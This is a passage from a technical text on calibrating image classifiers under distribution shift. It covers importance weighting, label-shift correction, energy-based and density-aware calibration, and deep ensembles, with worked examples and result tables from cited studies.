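Calibrating a classifier in several training domains prepares it for unseen targets, but developers can often collect unlabelled inputs from the target itself. A hospital about to install a classifier, for example, can collect thousands of its own scans within weeks, although a radiologist would need much longer to label them. The methods below use such inputs, or a substitute for them, to improve on a temperature fitted to source data. No method can succeed on every shift without target labels, so each depends on an assumption about the shift.

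| Method | Extra information | Assumption that replaces the target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled target inputs | Covariate shift, and a source that contains every kind of target input |
| Label-shift correction | Unlabelled target inputs | Only the class frequencies change |
| Perturbed validation images | None | The perturbations resemble the shift |
| Temperatures predicted per domain | Labelled data from several domains | The new domain resembles the known ones |
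| Density-aware calibration | None | Accuracy falls with distance from the training data in a predictable way |
| Energy-based calibration, or any calibrator fitted with unrelated images | A few hundred or thousand unrelated images | Confidence on unrelated images shows how far to lower it on shifted ones |
| Average thresholded confidence | Unlabelled target inputs | Accuracy equals the share of answers above a fixed threshold, before and after the shift |
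| Expectation consistency loss | Unlabelled target inputs during training | Covariate shift, and a model of the labels that stays accurate on the target |

### Weighting the source examples

Under covariate shift, weighting source examples by the target-to-source density ratio w(x) gives the average loss on the target:

$$E_{\text{target}}[\ell(X,Y)] = E_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)]$$

Importance weighting takes ℓ to be the calibration loss, such as the NLL at temperature T, and chooses the T that minimises the right-hand side. This needs source labels and the weights, but no target labels.

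Take the two scanning machines, which supply equal shares of the source scans, with accuracies of 0.95 (new machine) and 0.65 (old machine) at a confidence of 0.8. Suppose a clinic takes 20% of its scans with the new machine and 80% with the old. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the weighted accuracy on the source is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.65 = 0.71$$

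The classifier's accuracy in the clinic is 0.71. If the network has two classes, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a logit gap of 1.39, and dividing the logits by T = 1.55 lowers the confidence to 0.71. The classifier is then calibrated for the clinic as a whole, although 0.71 is still too low for the new machine's scans and too high for the old one's.

In practice the weights are unknown. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate them by training a second classifier, a discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives an input the probability g(x) of coming from the source, then

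$$w(x) = \frac{1 - g(x)}{g(x)}$$

In the example, an ideal discriminator outputs g = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71 for the new machine's scans, which gives them a weight of 0.4, and g = 0.38 for the old machine's scans, which gives them a weight of 1.6.

Small errors in g matter most where g is small. An input with g = 0.02 has a weight of 49, but its weight becomes 99 if the discriminator outputs 0.01. Park and colleagues derive an upper bound on the target calibration error in which the discriminator's squared error is multiplied by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. This factor is about 46 when U is 1.6 and about 69 million when U is 90.

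Their algorithm minimises this bound, which differs slightly from the weighted loss. The bound adds 0.5 to every weight, so the weights in the example become 0.9 and 2.1 and the confidence becomes 0.74 instead of 0.71. Minimising the bound therefore leaves the temperature closer to the ordinary source fit.

### Large weights and missing overlap

Large weights also waste data. A common measure of how much information n weighted examples carry is the effective sample size,

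$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If half of 5,000 held-out scans have a weight of 0.4 and half have a weight of 1.6, the effective sample size is about 3,700 unweighted scans. If the old machine instead supplied only 1% of the source scans but 90% of the clinic's, its 50 held-out scans would each have a weight of 90, the other 4,950 would each have a weight of about 0.1, and the effective sample size would be 62. An accuracy near 0.7 estimated from this sample would have a standard error of 0.058, compared with 0.006 for 5,000 unweighted scans.

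*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) bounds the variance of the weighted loss. In one case of the bound, for a loss between 0 and 1 with target average R, the variance is at most E[w²] − R², where E[w²] is the average squared weight over the source. In the example with 1% old scans, E[w²] is 81, and dividing 5,000 by 81 gives the same 62.

Weighting cannot help if the source has no examples of some kind of target input, as with the stamped scans. A good discriminator then separates the two sets perfectly and gives every source scan a weight near zero. If the weights are equal, rescaling them to average 1 gives the same fit as the unweighted source data. If they differ slightly, rescaling magnifies the differences, and a few scans with no special relevance to the target may determine the temperature.

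To increase the overlap, both papers compute the weights from features that make source and target hard to tell apart. Park and colleagues train a feature map against a discriminator until the discriminator does poorly, then fit a new discriminator on the learned features. This keeps the weights moderate but can break the covariate shift assumption. A feature map that ignores the stamp makes the two sets of scans look identical, so all weights are 1. But if the new machine prints negatives, a bright patch means a tumour in one set and healthy tissue in the other.

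### Experiments with estimated weights

Park and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and office objects in Amazon product pictures or photographs from a high-quality camera. The table gives the ECE on the target, averaged over ten runs for methods that involve randomness.

| Source → target | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and aligned features |
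|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| Camera → Amazon | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

The full method beat temperature scaling in every row, but using the weights alone gave worse calibration than temperature scaling in two of them. The results also varied between runs. From MNIST to SVHN, the full method averaged 0.086 with a standard deviation of 0.056. Park and colleagues attribute this variation to the discriminator, since the estimated weights for the same images changed greatly from run to run.

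In the last row, temperature scaling nearly doubled the calibration error. The network was right on 30% of the Amazon pictures, so an ECE of 0.662 implies an average confidence of about 0.96. The held-out source set had only 74 images, and the network probably classified nearly all of them correctly, in which case the best temperature on the source is very low.

Pampari and Ermon tested weighting without the errors that come from estimating the weights. They trained small networks to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes and changed the class proportions between source and target, so they knew the exact weights. When the class ratio went from 1:4 to 4:1, the uncorrected network had an ECE of 0.134, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.124. Weighted temperature scaling reduced it to 0.030, almost the same as the 0.027 achieved with labelled target data. Changing class proportions is ordinarily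 label shift, but it is also covariate shift if every picture clearly belongs to one class.

Most of this gain disappeared with estimated weights. The researchers moved networks between all 12 pairs of domains in Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. The weights lowered the ECE of temperature scaling in six cases and raised it in six. The average ECE was 0.096 without weights and 0.098 with them. In another test, adding enough random noise to the true weights made the weighted method worse than no correction.

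### Reducing the effect of extreme weights

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) proposed two repairs, together called TransCal, in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*. TransCal also replaces the NLL or squared error with a weighted ECE.

The first repair raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the weights are unchanged, and at λ = 0 they are all 1, which gives ordinary source calibration. In the clinic with 20% new scans, λ = 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.75, between the correct values of 0.71 for the clinic and 0.80 for the source. In the example with 1% old scans, λ = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 62 to about 840, but the old machine's scans make up 23% of the weighted sample instead of 90%.

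TransCal chooses λ and T together by minimising the estimated calibration error. This avoids tuning by hand, but the λ that gives the lowest estimate may not give the most accurate one.

The second repair is a control variate, a standard way of reducing variance by using a quantity whose true average is known. The weights should average 1 over the source. If they average 1.1 in a sample, and examples with large weights tend to add most to the estimated error, the estimate is probably too high, so the method subtracts an amount proportional to the excess 0.1. Another correction does the same with the network's accuracy on the source. However, weights raised to a power below 1 no longer average 1. In the example with 1% old scans, they average 0.41 at λ = 0.5.

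The table compares the methods on networks trained with domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target inputs to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that such networks were more accurate on the target than networks trained on the source alone, but worse calibrated. The last column gives the ECE when target labels are used to fit the temperature.

| ECE on the target | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Target labels |
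|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, average of six transfers | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.116 | 0.061 |
| ImageNet photographs → sketches | 0.197 | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.047 |
| Simulated → real images | 0.305 | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.161 | 0.074 |

TransCal removed about half of the uncorrected error, while the earlier weighting method did no better than ordinary temperature scaling. On 12 transfers between categories of Amazon product reviews, TransCal reduced the average ECE from 0.167 to 0.059. Temperature scaling reached 0.092, and calibration with target labels reached 0.022. In every case, a better temperature existed than the one estimated from the weighted source data.

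### Correcting for changed class frequencies

If only the class frequencies change, a simpler calculation replaces the density ratio. Let p(y) be the frequency of class y in the source and q(y) its frequency in the target. Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probability:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{j}\frac{q(j)}{p(j)}\,p(j \mid x)}$$

The only unknowns are the frequencies of the K classes in the target data. Saerens and colleagues showed in 2002 how to estimate them from unlabelled target inputs. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar adapted the method to neural networks in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019). The adapted method has four steps.

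1. Calibrate the network on held-out source data.
2. Start with the source frequencies as a guess for q.
3. Correct the probabilities of all target inputs with the formula, and average them to get a new guess.
4. Repeat the third step until the guess stops changing.

The earlier diagnostic test, with 78% positive results in the target, illustrates the procedure. The source probabilities of illness are 0.75 after a positive result and 0.125 after a negative one, so the first average is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61. The next two averages are 0.68 and 0.73, and the sequence converges to 0.80, the true share of ill patients under label shift. Under covariate shift, the true share is the first average, 0.61, so the user has to know which kind of shift has occurred.

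Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood behind this procedure is concave, so the iteration reaches the best possible fit. But the procedure requires probabilities that are right on average for every class, and temperature scaling does not ensure this. On CIFAR-10, they found that after temperature scaling, each class's average predicted probability differed systematically from its frequency, even on source data. They therefore add a constant to each class's logit and fit the K constants together with T, a method they call bias-corrected temperature scaling.

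In one experiment, the CIFAR-10 test set was resampled with random class proportions. Under the most extreme shift, with 8,000 examples, the median squared error of the estimated ratios q(y)/p(y) was 0.0080 without calibration, 0.0069 after temperature scaling and 0.0002 after bias-corrected temperature scaling. An alternative method, which solves linear equations based on how often the network confuses each pair of classes, had an error of about 0.0009 whether or not the network was calibrated, so it is the better choice when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

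On retina photographs, when the share of healthy eyes changed from 73% to 50%, the correction improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points after temperature scaling and by 4.6 after bias-corrected temperature scaling. Alexandari and colleagues measured ECE only on unshifted data, so their experiments show that the estimated class frequencies were nearly right, but not how well calibrated the final probabilities were on shifted data.

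### Calibrators that need no target inputs

A developer may have to finalize the calibrator before seeing any target inputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe several methods for this situation in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* All of them change either the calibration set or the form of the temperature.

In 2021, Tomani and colleagues applied random perturbations to the held-out source images before fitting the calibrator. In the earlier two-class example, fitting on source images alone gave T = 1.82 and left confidence on shifted images 0.14 too high. If half of the calibration images are perturbed and behave like the shifted ones, T rises to 2.39. Confidence is then 0.84 on source images, which is 0.06 too low, and 0.78 on shifted images, which is 0.08 too high. The method spreads the error over both kinds of image only if the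 perturbations match the shift, so blurring photographs does not correct confidence on sketches.

Yu and colleagues (2022) avoided this compromise by letting the temperature depend on the domain. They fitted temperatures on several labelled domains and trained a regression model to predict the temperature for new data. If clear images need T = 1.82 and heavily blurred ones T = 3.54, the model might predict about 2.7 for moderate blur. It has no basis for predicting the temperature for fog or a new camera unless a labelled domain resembles them. Roschewitz and colleagues call the need for several representative domains highly impractical.

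Density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs data from only one domain. For each input, it measures the distance to the nearest training examples in the representations at several of the network's layers, and uses these distances to adjust the temperature. It can be combined with temperature scaling or most other post-hoc methods.

Suppose a simplified version uses one distance d, with the fitted rule T = 1 + 0.82d. A typical source image has d = 1, so its temperature is 1.82, as before. A shifted image with d = 3 gets T = 3.46, which turns a logit gap of 3 into a confidence of 0.70, the correct value. But distance measures how unfamiliar an image is, which does not always match how often the model is wrong. If images at d = 3 are as easy as the source images, with a logit gap of 4 and an accuracy of 0.90, the rule gives them a confidence of 0.76, which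 is too low.

### Energy and unrelated images

Kim and Kwon, in 2024, based the temperature on the energy of the logits, defined as

$$F(z) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Large logits give a low energy. For two classes, logits of 4 and 0 have an energy of −4.02, and logits of 1 and 0 have an energy of −1.31. Networks tend to produce smaller logits on unfamiliar images, so predictions with high energy are more likely to be wrong.

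The method fits one normal distribution P₁ to the energies of held-out examples that the network classified correctly. It fits another, P₂, to the energies of examples it got wrong together with images unrelated to the task. Kim and Kwon used Textures, a collection of photographs of surfaces and patterns. The temperature for an input with logits z is

$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z))$$

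where T₀ is the ordinary fitted temperature. The two multipliers θ₁ and θ₂ minimise the squared error between probabilities and labels over the source examples and the unrelated images.

Suppose T₀ is 1.5, both multipliers are 2, and the energy distributions are centred on −10 for correct answers and −5 for incorrect ones, each with a standard deviation of 2. An input with energy −10 then gets T = 1.12, and one with energy −5 gets T = 1.88. An input with energy −20 gets T = 1.50 because both densities are almost zero there. Inputs with extremely large logits, which Hein and colleagues showed can occur far from the training data, therefore get only the ordinary correction, T₀.

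Unrelated images have no correct class, so energy-based calibration gives them an artificial label, a vector of zeros with one entry per class. The predicted probabilities can't match this label because they must sum to 1, but the squared error Σp_k² is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. Labeling the images with 1/K for every class would give the same result, because the two squared errors differ only by the constant 1/K.

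The choice of label does matter under NLL, because a label of zeros gives zero loss whatever the network predicts, so the images would have no effect. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore used the uniform label when they added unrelated images to the data for fitting temperature scaling and other calibrators. They did this to test whether the benefit of Kim and Kwon's method came from the energy formula or from the extra images.

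The number of unrelated images controls how far confidence falls. In the two-class example, suppose the network gives unrelated images a logit gap of 3.

| Calibration set | T | Confidence on source images (accuracy 0.90) | Confidence on shifted images (accuracy 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 1.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One unrelated image for every ten source images | 2.04 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
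| Equal numbers | 3.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Equal numbers of source and unrelated images happen to give the right confidence on the shifted images, but the procedure does not guarantee this. If the accuracy after the shift were 0.80, the same calibrator would be underconfident on both the shifted and the source images. Roschewitz and colleagues tried different proportions on eight tasks and settled on about one unrelated image for every ten source images.

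Kim and Kwon compared energy-based calibration with many post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. They reported that it gave the best results and that combining it with density-aware calibration improved them further. The method depends on smaller logits, and image corruption is the kind of shift most likely to produce them.

### Estimating accuracy from a threshold

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates a network's accuracy on unlabelled target data. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source answers below it equals the source error rate. Its estimate of target accuracy is the share of target answers above that threshold. The network's average confidence on the target data can then be compared with this estimate.

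For example, suppose a network is right on 800 of 1,000 source examples, and its confidence is above 0.62 on 800 of them. If its confidence is above 0.62 on 550 of 1,000 target examples, its estimated accuracy on the target is 0.55. If its average target confidence is 0.70, the network appears overconfident by 0.15, and one can raise the temperature until the average confidence is 0.55. Garg and colleagues tested the estimate on synthetic corruptions, newly collected test sets and unfamiliar subpopulations, and found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

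The estimate is reliable only if the confidences change when the accuracy does. If the two scanning machines produce the same distribution of confidences, with an average of 0.8, the share above the threshold is 80% in every clinic. The estimated accuracy is then 0.8 whether the true accuracy is 0.95 or 0.65.

### Training for calibration on the target

Importance weighting is meant to make the whole source distribution resemble the target. Dong and colleagues argue that calibration requires only a weaker condition, that source and target predictions made with the same confidence are equally accurate. Their expectation consistency loss trains the network towards this condition.

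The method sorts source and target inputs into bins by confidence. For each group, it averages the estimates from its extra output layer, which learns the true probabilities from source labels:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{B} w_j\,\bigl|\hat q_{\text{source},j} - \hat q_{\text{target},j}\bigr|$$

Here w_j is the share of target inputs in bin j, and the two averages are the estimated accuracies of the source and target inputs in that bin. If the source inputs at confidence 0.8 have an average of 0.80 and the target inputs have an average of 0.71, the difference of 0.09 adds to the loss. Training changes the network until inputs with the same confidence have similar estimated accuracy in both domains. The full loss also includes the NLL, which keeps the network accurate.

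Networks train on small batches, where the difference between two averages is usually too large, for the same reason that small bins inflate ECE. Dong and colleagues therefore keep running averages for each bin across batches. They prove that the gradient is unbiased when these averages do not depend on the current batch.

They tested the loss by holding out one domain as the target and training on the others. For ImageNet, they instead used the ordinary photographs as the source. The table shows the top-label ECE for three of the tasks. PseudoCal, a 2024 method, fits a temperature on synthetic target data made by blending images.

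| Network and target | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet sketches | 0.643 | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.173 | 0.146 | 0.015 |

Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points in the digit experiments. The improvement over TransCal is large, although part of it may come from retraining the network instead of fitting a single temperature. The gain over PseudoCal is clear only on SVHN.

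If the extra layer's estimates were accurate on target inputs, one could report them directly as confidences, but if they are wrong, training aligns the network with them anyway. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the loss also cannot handle label shift, because label shift changes the true probabilities.

### What a small labelled sample adds

Labels from the target make all of these assumptions unnecessary. In the stamped-scan example, a radiologist could settle whether the new machine prints negatives by labelling one stamped scan, but no number of unlabelled scans would be enough.

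Temperature scaling needs few labels because it fits only one number, the temperature T. In the two-class example, the shifted images have an accuracy of 0.70 and the source temperature leaves an error of 0.14. Fitting T on labelled target examples sets the confidence to their observed accuracy. With 10 examples, the average error is 0.11, so the labels barely help. With 100 it is 0.04, and with 1,000 it is 0.01. A hundred labels would be too few for a more flexible calibrator such as histogram binning. With 15 bins, each bin would have about seven examples, and its estimated accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.18.

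In Pampari and Ermon's 12 Office-Home transfers, recalibrating with labels for 30% of each target domain, or roughly 730 to 1,330 images, reduced the average ECE to 0.036, compared with 0.098 for weighting with unlabelled images. On their office photographs, temperature scaling with about 150 labelled images from the high-quality camera gave a higher ECE (0.047) than the uncorrected network (0.038), which was already fairly well calibrated. The difference could easily be chance, because the test set had only about 350 images.

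The labelled examples must be a random sample of the target. If a hospital sends a physician the scans on which its model is least confident, it gets labels for those scans, but the model's accuracy on them is lower than on all scans at the clinic. A temperature fitted only to them could be too high for the rest. Labels also describe the target only as it was when someone collected them, so a clinic that replaces its scanner has to label a new sample.

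## Why ensembles stay better calibrated, and their limits

Deep ensembles use no information about the target distribution. Yet on the advertising records and distorted photographs of the 2019 benchmark, a deep ensemble had better median Brier scores and NLL than temperature scaling and every other method tested. A simple inequality about averages explains much of this advantage and some of the ways ensembles fail.

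### Building an ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this four-step method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) as an easier alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights.

1. Choose a network and a proper scoring rule as its training loss. The usual NLL qualifies.
2. Make M copies of the network and give each one different random starting weights. The recommended M is 5.
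3. Train every copy on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently for each.
4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their probabilities.

The copies differ because the training loss has many minima, and the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a copy reaches. Older ensemble methods often train each member on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made neural networks worse. A resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and losing the rest hurts the networks more than the extra variety helps.

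### Why averaging lowers confidence

Let p_{m,k} be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let k* be the class the ensemble predicts. No member can give k* more than its own largest probability, so

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k^*}}_{\text{ensemble's confidence}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_{m,k}}_{\text{members' average confidence}}$$

The two sides are equal only if k* is the top class of every member. An ensemble is therefore never more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident whenever they predict different classes.

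If one member gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.2, 0.8), the ensemble averages these to (0.55, 0.45). Its confidence is 0.55, although its members' confidences average 0.85. If both members give (0.9, 0.1), the ensemble's confidence stays at 0.9. Temperature scaling cannot lower confidence only where members disagree, because on a two-class problem it changes every confidence of 0.9 to the same value.

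Averaging also improves the Brier score. The ensemble's score equals its members' average score minus the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes, an identity used in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022). In the example, the variance is 0.35² for each class, or 0.245 in total. If the first class is correct, the members score 0.02 and 1.28, which average 0.65, and the ensemble scores 0.405. The difference is the same if the second class is correct. The identity holds for every input and label, so no dataset shift can make an ensemble's Brier score worse than its members' average, but there is no such guarantee for ECE.

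### Why disagreement grows with shift

All ensemble members learn from the same labels, so training pushes them towards the same predictions on source data. On inputs far from the source data, their predictions depend more on each member's initial weights.

In the earlier two-class example, a network with a fixed temperature of 1.82 had a confidence of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.70 on shifted images. Suppose five such networks all agree on half of the shifted images, and on the other half one of the five predicts the other class.

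| Shifted images | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network, all images | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Ensemble, images where all five agree | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble, images where one dissents | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Ensemble, all images | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.14 to 0.04, partly because confidence falls and partly because the majority is right more often than a single member. On source images, where the five members almost always agree, confidence stays near 0.90. These numbers are invented, and disagreement among members need not rise as fast as their error rate.

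Experiments confirm that ensemble members disagree more on shifted data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. As they added members to the ensemble, the entropy of its predictions on the letters grew quickly, while dropout still gave some letters a confidence close to 1. Abe and colleagues found that the variance among members was generally higher on shifted images, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet.

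Abe and colleagues then found that disagreement adds very little information beyond the members' own uncertainty. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which makes an ensemble's uncertainty equal to the members' average uncertainty plus the variance among them (0.25 + 0.245 = 0.495 in the example above). When they compared source and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, the variance differed by at most a few percentage points between the two sets. Disagreement rises under shift because shifted data contain more images on which each network is already uncertain. If a shift leaves every member confident, the members will probably agree as well.

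An ensemble's confidence can also fall more slowly than its accuracy. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the test images by distance from the nearest training image. Predictions became less certain with distance, but accuracy fell faster, so predictions for the most distant images were the most overconfident.

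### Averaging calibrated networks

On source data, the inequality implies that if the members are calibrated, an ensemble more accurate than they are on average must be underconfident. Suppose every member's average confidence equals its accuracy, and the members are right 70% of the time on average. The ensemble's average confidence is then at most 0.70, so if it is right 75% of the time, it is underconfident by at least 0.05. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) state the same result in reverse: if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated on average, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average.

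Averaging can make an ensemble underconfident because it doesn't count agreement between members as extra evidence. If half of all patients have a disease, and two calibrated doctors with independent evidence each give a patient a 0.8 probability of having it, each doctor's odds are 4 to 1 and the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Averaging gives 0.8. Networks that share their training data are far from independent, so the correct probability is usually somewhere between the average and the combined probability.

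Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100.

| | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble first, then one temperature | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

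Calibrating the members first more than doubled the ensemble's ECE compared with leaving them overconfident. The gain in accuracy alone accounts for 7.6 of the resulting 13.2 points of ECE, and disagreement among the members probably accounts for most of the rest. The uncorrected ensemble was probably underconfident too. Its members' average confidence was at most about 81%, so that average could exceed the ensemble's accuracy by no more than about 2 points, much less than the ECE of 5.9 points.

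Wu and Gales also found underconfidence when they averaged calibrated networks on CIFAR-100, but in their results it mattered less whether calibration came before or after averaging. For a Wide ResNet, the ensemble's ECE was 1.88% with temperatures applied to the members and 1.82% with one temperature applied to the average. Using a separate temperature for each of six confidence ranges reduced it to 1.20%.

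Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' predictions first and then fitting a single temperature to the result. In all their experiments this temperature was below 1, so it raised the ensemble's confidence. Under shift, that could undo the lower confidence that makes ensembles useful. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, using networks trained on 1,000 images. The ensemble's ECE was 15.1% before temperature scaling, worse than the 6.6% of its members, and 1.7% after. But the shift was mild, lowering the ensemble's accuracy only from about 70% to 65%. A later section compares averaging before and after temperature scaling on natural shifts.

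### Ensembles and data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its examples. One popular form, mixup, blends two images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Training on such labels lowers a network's confidence, which helps a single overconfident network, but combining networks in an ensemble lowers confidence further.

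Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, trained deep ensembles of four Wide ResNets with different kinds of augmentation. The table gives the ensembles' ECE in per cent. The corrupted columns are averaged over all distortions and severities in the corruption benchmarks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
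|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| Mixup | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Mixup on overconfident classes only | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| AugMix | 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

Mixup made the ensembles more accurate but far worse calibrated on ordinary images. On corrupted images it improved calibration, because the ensemble trained without it was still overconfident there. Temperature scaling showed the same trade-off earlier, when the temperature chosen for the shifted images was too high for the source images.

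The third row shows the correction that Wen and colleagues propose. After each pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images, and in the next pass they apply mixup only to the classes on which the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10 these tended to be difficult classes such as cats and dogs. The correction worked well for a kind of ensemble that needs fewer computing resources, but only partly for deep ensembles.

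AugMix combines several distorted versions of the same image without changing the label. It worked best for deep ensembles on three of the four test sets, but standard training gave a lower ECE on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. Part of AugMix's success on corrupted images may come from training the network on distortions, which might not help with images from a new hospital or country.

Augmentation can also make members differ. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, gave each member a different augmentation and mixed in some unaltered images to keep calibration from worsening on ordinary data. This improved accuracy and calibration on source and shifted data.

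### One larger network instead

Abe and colleagues also tested whether one larger network can do as well as an ensemble, by comparing four ResNet-18 networks with one Wide ResNet of similar accuracy. The ensemble and the Wide ResNet had the same Brier score on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on CIFAR-10.1 (0.210), a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

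They then compared their ensembles with 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. For single networks, accuracy on the source almost determines accuracy on a shifted test set. The ensembles followed the same trend, and they also matched the single networks' trends on NLL, Brier score and a squared version of calibration error. This held even for ensembles that mixed different architectures. After a shift, an ensemble does better than its members, but about as well as one would expect from any network that does equally well on the source.

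The studies by Ovadia and colleagues and by Abe and colleagues answer different questions, though their results seem to contradict each other. In their wider-network control, Ovadia and colleagues found that extra parameters alone did not reproduce the ensemble's results. Abe and colleagues chose single networks that already matched an ensemble on the source data and found that these also matched it after a shift. Their direct comparisons also used milder shifts, such as new photographs of the same classes, than the strongest distortions in the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues.

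Abe and colleagues concede that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, whereas averaging several copies of an existing network reliably improves on it. A single network that does match the ensemble needs only one run per prediction, so it may need less computation.

### Combining two kinds of network

The ensemble members discussed so far differ mainly in their random starting weights. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined two deliberately different networks: a standard one trained on all the available signals, and a robust one built to ignore signals that may disappear after a shift, for example by keeping a pretrained network frozen and learning only a new final layer. They fit a temperature to each network so that its average confidence equals its accuracy on source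 data, and then average the probabilities.

| Average accuracy over 11 natural shifts (%) | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust network | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Both, calibrated on the source and averaged | 90.3 | 74.5 |

Here calibrating the members first helps, because it keeps the more overconfident network from determining the ensemble's prediction every time the two disagree. Suppose the standard network gives class A a probability of 0.99 and the robust network gives class B 0.80. The average for A is 0.595, so the ensemble predicts A. If calibration lowers 0.99 to 0.75, the average for A is 0.475 and the ensemble predicts B. Over the 11 shifts and three more, calibrating the members on source data raised target accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7%. Weighting the networks to maximise accuracy on source data gave only 72.1%.

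The gains are in accuracy, and the members did not stay calibrated. From source to target, ECE rose from 1.6% to 11.3% for the standard network and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the robust one. On satellite data from Africa, after training on other continents, the robust network was five percentage points more accurate than the standard one but six points less confident. The ensemble was still slightly more accurate than either.

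Variety alone did not produce these gains. On the datasets with several copies of each kind of network, two standard networks reached 68.8% on the target, two robust ones 76.2%, and one of each 76.5%. Mixing the two kinds therefore added little on the target compared with using two robust networks, but it helped more on the source, where the mixed pair reached 91.8% and the two robust networks 89.7%.

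The method fails if a signal's relationship to the label reverses. In one test, most training photographs of waterbirds had water in the background, and the shifted test set put them on land. Kumar and colleagues prove in a simplified model that an ensemble's accuracy then lies between that of its two members, and they found the same in their three tests of this kind. A user who knew that the background would reverse would get higher accuracy from the robust network alone.

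### Bayesian methods and pretrained networks

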